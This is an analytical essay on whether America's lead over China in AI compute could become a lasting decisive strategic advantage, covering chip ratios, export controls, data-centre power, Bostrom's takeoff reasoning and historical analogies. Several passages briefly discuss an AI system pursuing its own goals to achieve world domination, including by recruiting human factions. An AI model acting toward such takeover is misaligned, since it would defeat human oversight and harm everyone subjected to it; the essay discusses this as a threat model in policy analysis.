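# Whether a lead in AI compute becomes a durable decisive strategic advantage

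## What compute is and how a lead in it might become power

Compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and it comes from specialised chips. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. A lead in compute might first become a lead in AI, then in the economy and the armed forces that come to depend on AI, and in the extreme case power over everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Some companies also have many more chips than their competitors, which raises the same question of whether a lead in compute becomes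 lasting power.

The evidence so far does not settle the matter. Wang puts American developers' lead in AI quality at only six to nine months, which looks small beside a sevenfold lead in chips. Chips may matter less than their owners hope. Alternatively, the lead might be much longer if Chinese developers could not copy American work, or half a year may already be a long lead in a field that moves this fast. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about what the chips do.

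### What the chips do

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, the chips turn the text into numbers and combine those with the weights to produce an answer.

Training sets a model's weights. The chips run the model on an enormous number of examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the developer stops. The result is a file containing the weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, which is why developers such as OpenAI guard the weights of their best systems. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.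 A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Running a finished model is called inference. Answering a customer's question takes some compute, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses a lot. Developers also need compute for experiments, in which they try out designs and training methods, usually on a smaller scale, before they commit to an expensive training run.

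The final training run is expensive, but it is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of one frontier run at about $500 million, expected $1–10 billion for the next generation, and said training compute was growing fivefold a year. Press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, put OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, with another $1 billion for research spread over several years. Those reports use "training" loosely, and Epoch AI concluded that most of the company's compute that year went to experiments rather than to inference or the runs that produced its released models. Final runs were also a small share of research and development compute at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that Epoch AI examined.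 Inference is also a large cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $2.7 billion on it in 2025, against $4.1 billion on training and research.

This division of the budget helps explain how a country short of chips can still produce a very good model. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can put them all on one flagship product and make it well, but it cannot make that product in volume or try out many others at the same time. China can likewise gather enough chips for a single competitive model, while the United States can train several at once and run them for far more users. Heim also compares AI systems to remote employees, and a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many. A compute lead may therefore give a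 country better AI or more AI, and comparing the two sides' best models shows only whose AI is better.

### From chips to lasting power

The idea that compute is the AI input to control is fairly recent. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) traces its policy form to Ben Buchanan, who named data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad" and argued that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage. Buchanan considered data an overrated choke point. Advanced chips come from few places, and a government can restrict their export. Scaling research had meanwhile shown that AI improved in a regular way as developers used more compute, so a model's compute budget became a convenient single measure of how advanced it was.

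*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a temporary lead in powerful AI can become permanent. On this view, the leader uses its AI to pull ahead in other fields, including new weapons, and past a certain point can hold or widen the gap indefinitely. The paper cites proponents including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI begins to improve explosively.

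Taken as a whole, the claim that a lead in chips becomes lasting power has five links:

1. The lead in chips lasts.
2. More chips give more capable AI, or more of it.
3. Followers cannot cancel this with cheaper methods, with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) or with stolen weights.
4. The lead in capability becomes economic or military dominance.
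5. The dominance lasts.

The claim fails if any of these fails, and each could fail for its own reasons. The lead in chips depends on power lines and building permits as well as chip factories. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but calls the lead fragile. In its financial model of where data centres pay best, the United States ranks joint first with the United Arab Emirates, but falls to fifth if American projects take a year longer to get running. The benefit of having more chips is also uncertain. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that AI performance has risen with training compute for over a decade, but that nobody knows whether this will continue.

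Copying is the obvious weak point in the argument that a compute lead brings power. Parrack regards the American lead in AI as close to illusory if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the secret methods behind them. But stealing a model's weights does not provide the chips needed to run a million copies of it. Parrack therefore argues that even if American and Chinese AI stayed at about the same quality, the United States could still deploy something like nine times as much of it. So the argument may hold even if the United States fails to keep the better model, provided that quantity alone is enough to bring dominance.

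It is far from clear whether it is enough. Brookings, a Washington think tank, writes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to human-level AI, but it describes China as more intent on other contests, such as making models efficient and getting them into use. A country might also gain dominance and then lose it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from one in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Only the second kind would satisfy the last link.

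A chain like this is easy to overrate because each step can look likely even when the whole chain does not. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the conclusion has about a 33% chance. At 90% per link, it has a 59% chance. These numbers are only illustrative. A low result would show that a lead in chips is a poor guide to who gains lasting dominance, but not that AI can never bring it, since a developer might get there another way, such as through a discovery that needs few chips.

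### Countries and companies

The links between compute and power can also hold for a state but fail for a company inside it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied frontier developers, all of them American, together probably used less than half. So a country can have a lead as large as America's while several of its companies compete, none of them far ahead of the others in chips. Those companies can also rent compute from each other. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops its own AI, now leases some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company can therefore erase a rival's advantage in chips by leasing capacity, which is much harder for a country under export controls.

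National totals can also overstate the gap between leading developers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it treats as decisive whether China can pool enough of its chips for at least one leading developer. In Parrack's figures, the national ratio is nine to one, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If Beijing pooled its chips and Washington did not, the gap between the top developers would shrink even though the national gap stayed the same.

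### Whether leads compound or erode

Those who believe that leads compound argue that more chips allow more experiments, which turn up better methods, which in turn get more out of every chip. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes this loop and expects it to tighten as AI systems do more of the research themselves. On this view, more efficient methods don't threaten the lead, because the leader can use them too, and on more chips. IAPS makes a similar point, noting that over the past decade developers responded to more efficient algorithms by training larger models. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are close behind because of gaps in the export controls and distillation, and that closing off both might secure an American lead of 12–24 months. This forecast comes from a company that competes with the developers it wants restricted. Others who consider compute the most important factor expect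 a shorter lead. In the scenario that AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends, China steals both methods and weights but still stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too few chips.

The opposite view is that AI spreads too fast for any lead to last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes this to falling training costs, published research, leaked secrets, and researchers who take their know-how to new jobs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that leads should shrink even without leaks, because each further increase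 in compute improves a model by less. Even a company whose computing budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's should eventually have little advantage. More recent measurements don't fit either view especially well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

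Both camps accept that the leader has many times the chips and is ahead by months. They disagree partly about how much of the catching up a government could prevent, and partly about what to measure. On the second question, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have since qualified their own argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, shows that convergence is certain only on a measure with a ceiling. Its example is a pair of software engineers who both use AI agents. One gives the agent jobs of a fixed length and wants them done correctly. Success cannot exceed 100%, so cheap and expensive models eventually become almost equally good for this engineer. The other wants the agent to take on ever longer jobs, and there the more expensive model can stay ahead permanently. This weakens some of Abiri's evidence. The gap between the two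 countries on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, but scores on any such exam bunch together as they near the maximum.

Whether a compute lead gives a lasting advantage matters most to those who want only a few actors to hold large numbers of chips, often for safety reasons. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race pushes developers to release models without prudent checks. Parrack argues that a country with a large compute lead has room to slow its most advanced research while it continues to deploy AI. If leads erode, the safety benefits of concentration last some months, until many others have the same capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that many actors would then have to comply with any rules, or the rules would have to be enforced through the hardware itself.

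If leads compound, concentrating compute would work as its supporters hope, but that success would itself be dangerous. Sytsma describes the result as a structural capacity for dominance, which exists whether or not its holder intends to use it. A government that restricts chips to a trusted few for safety would also be choosing who gets that capacity. It might have to choose early, because in Sytsma's simulations a follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is still small, which is also when it is hardest to tell a passing lead from a permanent one.

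## What a decisive strategic advantage is and when it lasts

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a level of technological and other advantages that would let one AI project "achieve complete world domination". The project could belong to a company or a government, or be an AI system pursuing its own goals. Other writers have since applied the term to whole countries. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, for example, asks whether AI could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage, and notes that people who want their country to race for AI rarely use the term.

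This definition is very demanding, because the holder must be able to prevail over everyone else, even if they all ally against it. But it requires only the ability to prevail, so an actor that had this ability for a single year, or never acted on it, would still have had a decisive strategic advantage.

### From a head start to a single power

Bostrom compares a project's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project almost certainly finishes before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects probably go through it at the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.

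Between these extremes, whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on when progress speeds up. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. For the first nine months, people outside the system do most of the work of improving the AI. It then reaches a crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and becomes strongly superintelligent three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, will not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap.

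Both projects go through the nine slow months, so those months don't affect the result. The leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover if its head start is longer than the fast part, which lasts three months here. A short head start is enough if the fast part is short. If there is no fast part, a six-month head start might not matter much. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps followers, but thinks a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist who drops out of the leader's slipstream. If an AI system ran its own development, a rival would also have no disgruntled staff to bribe or hire.

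With such an advantage, the leader could disable its competitors and form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Countries might also create a singleton by agreement rather than by conquest. Bostrom thinks a singleton could last forever if it could prevent challenges from within. On this account, a temporary lead becomes permanent because the leader acts before losing it.

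Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes an objection by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by keeping them secret. A small group that did keep its technology secret would still have to out-produce the rest of the world. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to do so. This is a good objection to a small company taking over the world but a much weaker one against a large country. By the same arithmetic, a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined.

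### Weaker kinds of advantage

A first-mover advantage is only a head start, and may be gone in a year. Market leadership means selling more than competitors, and even a company with most of the market is subject to a government that can tax it, expropriate it or break it up. Military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, since it means a good chance of beating a particular opponent. But it falls short of domination if the loser can do unacceptable damage in return, as any country with enough nuclear missiles can. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

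Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as durable, but a country that is permanently poorer than its rival can still refuse to obey it. A new weapon might also let a country dominate others without a lasting economic lead.

Who controls the AI also matters. Grace points out that AI systems could be worth more than all human labour combined without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different owners control different copies.

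### Having it, using it and keeping it

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who could dominate the world might decide not to. A state would not normally stake all its territory on a 10% chance of growing tenfold. Its leaders may have moral objections or distrust their own forecasts. They may also fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so all sixty have a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Conquest also takes resources and lives, though Bostrom expects it to take fewer as the lead grows. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted than one that had to fight a nuclear war. Bostrom doubts that these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI as much as they restrain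 people.

A reasonable test of durability is whether the advantage would survive the follower's best feasible response. A response is feasible if the follower has the resources for it and would think of it in time. The follower might build the same technology, steal it, join forces with others, or attack before the lead matures. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even bomb them, to stop it from building superintelligence alone.

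Because the leader can act too, the test largely depends on whether the leader can turn its lead into control before the follower can restore the balance. An advantage that would disappear in four years can still bring lasting domination if the leader needs only two years to disarm everyone else and chooses to do it, but it fails the test if the leader does nothing.

### The American nuclear monopoly

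The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Bostrom writes that it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one. The figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a historical study, make it doubtful that the United States could have dominated the world immediately. It had 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took almost two days to assemble one bomb. When the air force simulated an attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target, and half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away.

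The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and American officials thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. War planners thought defeating it would take a large army as well as atomic bombs, in more or less a repeat of the Second World War. The United States could more plausibly have achieved domination by building more bombs, since its stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly. One participant in Grace's reading group doubted that bombing a few cities would have been enough, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42.

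Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build a bomb. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread, but leaders spoke of it cryptically because it conflicted with an American ideal of never striking first. The official American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would instead have given up the US nuclear monopoly to an international agency, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

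The US nuclear monopoly probably had some effect on Soviet behaviour. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946, and when the United States got around the Berlin blockade, Soviet leaders accepted defeat instead of escalating. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but concedes there is little direct evidence that this fear affected the decisions over Berlin. In any case, the United States was far from able to dictate terms.

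The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on guesses about when that would happen. So a leader may not know how long it has to act. The monopoly was not durable when left unused, and we can still only speculate about whether the United States could have made it permanent by force.

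### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in industry lasted much longer but never came close to decisive. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 1.9% in 1750 and 22.9% in 1880, so even then more than three-quarters of the world's industry was elsewhere. The lead also built up slowly. The economy grew by less than 2% a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and steam power had its greatest effect on productivity nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent. Britain used its wealth to build an empire, but the other great powers had decades to respond and stayed independent.

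Britain also tried hard to stop others from copying it. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Parliament did not lift the last controls on machinery until 1843. By then French manufacturers had lured workers away with high wages, and the American Francis Cabot Lowell had obtained the design of the power loom. Having a machine was not always enough, and when a spinning mule, then an advanced machine, reached Philadelphia in 1783, nobody there managed to assemble it. Still, the flow of people and designs was too great to stop, and Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* describes a policy that became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

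Britain kept its lead for a time after the technology spread. In 1903 Lancashire still had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles, although the methods were common knowledge and its mills paid about six times Japanese wages. Crafts credits Lancashire's concentration of suppliers, skilled workers and marketing expertise, which was hard to reproduce elsewhere. So a lead can last for decades after its methods become known and still give its holder no power over a rival government.

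Britain lost its overall economic lead because other countries grew faster, and better protection of British secrets would not have prevented this. *British Economic Growth and Development* explains that their faster growth was bound to happen after 1870, while they were catching up. The United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their service industries, and their relative productivity in manufacturing mattered less. Crafts (1998), in *Forging Ahead and Falling Behind*, adds that American growth in the early twentieth century was quite different in kind, and names natural resources as one cause.

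### Six technology races

Bostrom also looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to gauge how far ahead a leading project tends to be.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
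| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36 months for the hydrogen bomb evidently end in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full two-stage design, rather than in 1953, when it tested a simpler bomb.

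Only the atomic bomb came close to letting its owner dominate. The United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs before either had a hydrogen bomb, and by 1970 the Soviet Union could destroy American cities with or without multiple warheads on its missiles. Satellites and astronauts brought mostly prestige. The leaders used their head starts to deter and impress, and lost them when the other side built its own version. Bostrom notes that spies and published research often helped the other side catch up, and that seeing an invention work can be enough to encourage others to develop it.

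These gaps are a rough guide at best. They measure the time to a rival's first success rather than to parity, and the United States still had many more warheads than the Soviet Union after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. They also come from races between two superpowers that were both trying hard. Without a determined rival, a lead can last far longer. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed it, though silk never gave China power over the rest of the world.

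### Whether a thirty-year lead is enough

All the gaps in Bostrom's table are much shorter than the 30-year lead that Daniel Kokotajlo considers decisive for the industrial age. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. It estimates that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910. In chess, which uses Elo ratings to rank players, a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. Most of the paper's other evidence is also military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

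Kokotajlo then supposes that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At 10 times the speed, a 3-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead then. At 100 times, 0.3 years, or under four months, would be enough. He puts the chance that a single project gains the capacity to take over the world in such a future at 30% or more. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdraws part of the argument, about how easily a leader could keep its lead as everyone speeds up. He stands by the 30-year claim but admits that he based it on some thought and no detailed investigation.

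Whether a lead is long enough depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. Dan Wang estimates that American developers are six to nine months ahead. At ten times the industrial-age speed, that lead would equal 5 to 7.5 years of industrial-age progress, well short of 30. At a hundred times, it would equal 50 to 75 years. The lead would reach 30 years at about 40 to 60 times the speed, in the middle of a range that Kokotajlo leaves open.

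The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it imagines an army going back in time to fight people who had no chance to prepare. No great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all its contemporaries, because rivals could see new weapons appear and copy them. Sinking an old fleet is also much easier than ruling the country that owned it. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 even though the United States was far more than 30 years ahead of them in military technology.

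As Kokotajlo says, small, advanced countries conquered large empires, but technology was seldom the only reason. When a member of Grace's reading group offered the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, others replied that disease had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also win by recruiting human factions. That is a reasonable point about AI, but the rebels' help makes the conquest poor evidence for how many years of technological lead are enough.

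The 30 years shrink to a few months only if everything needed for domination speeds up by the same factor. Designing weapons might become 100 times faster while building factories becomes only five times faster. Thirty years' worth of factory building would then take six years, and a leader four months ahead would have excellent designs but few weapons. The United States was in a similar position in 1947, when it had known for two years how to make an atomic bomb but had only 13 of them.

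The leader could also benefit if research speeds up much more than leaks and spying. Kokotajlo expects this because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. Britain had to keep the secrets of a whole economy for decades, while an AI company might only have to keep its own for a few months. Christiano still doubts that a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. He also agrees that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

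## How large the lead in chips is and whether it can be kept

Estimates from late 2026 put the American lead in compute over China at between 7 and 9 to 1, higher than older estimates. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, gives 7 to 1 without stating a method. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives 8 to 1 overall and about 10 to 1 between the two countries' top five developers. Parrack uses 9 to 1.

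| Source | Period | US-to-China ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | End of 2025 (projected) | 3.1 | Number of AI chips |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 5 | Shares of the world's advanced AI chips |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | 2025 | About 5 | AI computing clusters, by location |
| RAND | 2025 | 6.4 | Shares of total compute |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 7 | Compute, no method given |
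| Institute for Progress | December 2026 | 8 | National compute |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 | AI compute |

The ratios differ partly because the sources count chips differently. CSIS has the lowest ratio because it counts all chips equally, although it notes that the American ones are better. More than half of the chips it counts for China are versions that Nvidia, the leading American designer, modified for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. Other researchers convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would have the same computing power.

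A count of clusters on Chinese soil excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as in Malaysia. CSIS also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimate that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, which would add at least 80% to the compute they can use. If a ratio of 9 to 1 left out these rented chips, including them would lower it to 5 to 1 or less.

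The newer estimates are higher, and Wang believes that the gap is widening. That is plausible, but the estimates count different things, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Even a single source may be inconsistent about the ratio. In Lennart Heim's article for RAND, a chart shows 77% of compute in the United States and 12% in China, which is about 6.4 times as much, while the text puts it at roughly ten times.

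### Countries, developers and projects

National ratios don't show how many chips any one developer has. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put Google's share at roughly a quarter by 2026, though Google doesn't use all of its chips for AI.

Parrack's ratio of about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart seems to conflict with the Institute for Progress's ratio of 10 to 1 between the two countries' top five developers. Both could be right if compute is more concentrated in China than in the United States. If the top five American developers were equal in size, a Chinese leader with 1/3.5 of the compute of one of them would have 57% of the compute held by China's top five. The two ratios may also be based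 on different data.

A single training run uses only part of a developer's chips. CSIS took the largest American training cluster to be xAI's in Memphis, which had about 100,000 chips. It thought China could match that cluster and probably keep up as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000 chips. Heim estimates that a Chinese developer would need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to equal 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. That many chips would be under 7% of the 4.6 million that CSIS expected China to have.

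### Why the lead needs constant renewal

Data-centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Old chips often still work, but new ones do more computing per dollar and per unit of electricity. The same paper cites an estimate that the equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as it costs to power.

A country's compute is therefore roughly what it has bought over the past few years. If China began adding as much each year as the United States does, the American lead would be gone within one chip lifetime, however large it was at the start. The lead would disappear sooner if purchases were growing rapidly. If each year's additions are double the previous year's and chips last five years, the latest year's purchases make up about half of all compute in use, and the last two years' more than three-quarters.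 The lead in 2029 will depend mostly on what both countries install in 2028 and 2029.

The United States is spending enough to maintain its lead. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. By these estimates, the United States was adding about 6.4 times as much compute as China, close to its existing lead of 5 to 1. AI Futures Project therefore expected the gap to stay about the same size.

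American chips are also improving faster than Chinese ones. David Feith writes in a Hudson Institute piece that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100. A Chinese company can therefore buy as many chips as its American competitor and still fall further behind.

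### Power and construction

Ch、ips can only be used once there are data centres with the power to run them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Some projects are much faster. OpenAI, for example, had power at the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

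Electricity is the usual cause of delay. In 2023, connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average, up from less than two years in 2000–2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many operators instead generate power on site from natural gas, which can save a year or more. But large gas turbines now take two to three years to deliver, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

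In the same paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or about 5.5% of the roughly $10 billion the site is worth over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A year's delay costs far less than a year's revenue because the site still earns most of that income later.

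This 5.5% figure is useful to a company deciding where to build, but it understates how much delays could shrink a national lead. The model covers ten countries, not including China, and values each site by the money it makes. If the amount of compute added in the United States each year were doubling annually, a one-year delay to every new project would leave the country with about half the compute it would otherwise have had.

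China, by contrast, has plenty of power but too few chips. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. Its advantage in power won't close the gap in compute until it has many more chips to run. AI Futures Project therefore expects energy to matter little through 2028, but thinks a longer race would favour China.

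American companies also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all advanced chips. A war over the island could stop most of the supply. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the lead would shrink gradually as those chips aged and Chinese factories kept producing new ones.

### Where China gets its compute

Chinese factories supply relatively little AI computing power. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1–2% as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result using assumptions that are deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei's output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would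 fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

If China had only its own chips, the American lead would grow towards 50 or even 100 to 1 as older chips went out of use. The lead is only 7 to 9 to 1, which suggests how much China still relies on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024.

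Forecasts differ on when Chinese factories might catch up. The main obstacle is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it. CSIS mentions reports that Huawei was testing its own machine and aimed for volume production by 2027. AI Futures Project expects significant numbers of domestically made chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Even if Huawei gets a machine working sooner than expected, it would still be far from producing millions of good chips.

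American export rules have repeatedly allowed Nvidia to sell useful chips to China. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 limits, and projected 1.9 million of later models such as the H20. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow exports of the H200, a stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Chinese developers could use it to build training clusters equal to American ones at about 50% higher cost, which a government that considered AI vital would easily afford. But Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants developers to buy Chinese ones, so the volume of imports depends on both governments.

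**Smuggling and evasion.** Heim writes that even the highest estimates of smuggling typically involved tens of thousands of chips. In a far larger breach, TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for a Chinese firm secretly acting for Huawei. Heim puts their combined computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute that China rents abroad. AI Futures Project blames weak enforcement and notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for the controls, has a budget of only $200 million.

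Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in other countries' data centres. Nobody knows how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and says the low end is more likely if press reports are accurate. At the high end, China would have several times as much compute as most estimates suggest, and the American lead would nearly disappear.

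### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the United States moved to restrict overseas rental of AI compute. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

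The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that accounts for both a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100s reach it, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work as a single system. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

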